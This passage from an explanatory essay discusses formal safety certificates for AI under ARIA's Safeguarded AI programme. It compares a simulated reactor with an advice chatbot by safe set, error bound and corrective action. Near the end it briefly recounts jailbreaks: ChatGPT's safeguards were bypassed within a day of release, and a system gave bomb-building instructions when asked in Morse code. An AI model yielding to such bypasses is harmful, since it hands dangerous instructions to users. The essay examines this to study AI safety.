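The change has reduced the planned work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a second funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, although the first group of projects continues. One of those teams has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

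ARIA doesn't say it made the change because safety margins left nothing to certify, so the change isn't evidence against certificates for physical systems. It does mean fewer demonstrations that could settle the dispute. A good model is also easier to find for software, because the programming language defines what a program does. But the model can still miss something. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

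Better tools for finding proofs could help where the set of certifiable actions is empty only because the method is crude. If the set is empty because nobody knows how people or forklifts will behave, a faster prover will only show sooner that it is empty. Ammann makes the related point that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. The error bound is one of these assumptions.

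### A reactor and an adviser

Gracia, Krupa and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor, a narrow physical task with measured results. A chatbot that gives personal advice and must never cause harm has an open, social task. A certificate with a margin requires a safe set, a bound on the model's error and an action that can correct a deviation.

| | Reactor | Chatbot that gives advice |
|---|---|---|
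| Safe set | Limits on temperature, concentration and output | No agreed definition of harmful advice |
| Error bound | No proven bound, but margins that held up in tests | No known bound on what readers will do |
| Corrective action | The controller can adjust the reactor at every update | The chatbot can decline to answer, but can't take back an answer |

For the chatbot, even the safe set is hard to define. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose somebody asks whether to leave their job, and we rate outcomes from 0 to 1. Leaving would lead to 0.4 and staying to 0.6. Advice to leave, if followed, causes harm with a default of 0.5 but not with a default of 0.3. Someone has to choose the default and rate the outcomes for every user, and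 Dalrymple and colleagues regard a full implementation as a considerable challenge.

The error bound is an even harder problem. A model that allows readers to react in any physically possible way is certainly sound, but no answer is certifiable under it, because even a soup recipe could lead somebody to do something terrible. A model that assumes readers react sensibly would let many answers be certified, but it would be wrong about some readers. To find a bound between these extremes, somebody would have to show how badly people can react to a given answer, including people who are ill, very young or trying to misuse it.

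The safety of the chatbot's default action, silence, is uncertain too. Silence is usually harmless, but not if the user has just asked what to do about an overdose. One option is to compare each answer with silence, as one of the guardrails described earlier does. Ammann lists specifications of this form among those the toolkit should support. Silence then passes by definition, but to certify any other answer, the chatbot would still need a model of what readers do.

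The evidence is much stronger for the reactor than for the electricity grid. Gracia and colleagues measured how often runs of a simulated reactor stayed within the limits. How well those measurements transfer to a real plant is a matter of judgement, and so is whether a grid resembles the reactor closely enough for the same approach to work.

For chatbots, the measurements are mostly of failures. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it for months. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. These cases show that the tests missed something, but they don't prove that no useful error bound exists. It is a judgement that nobody will find one soon, though a reasonable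 one, because anyone can say so little about the worst reaction to an answer.

Physical tasks aren't always easier to certify than social ones. A household robot, another example in the original proposal, has to avoid harming people in any home it might enter, so its safe set and error bound are nearly as hard to define as the chatbot's. A telephone service that can only play one of fifty approved messages deals with people, yet an engineer could prove that it never says anything else. As with the approved DNA sequences, a board would have to judge the messages, and the service couldn't help callers whose questions the messages don't cover.
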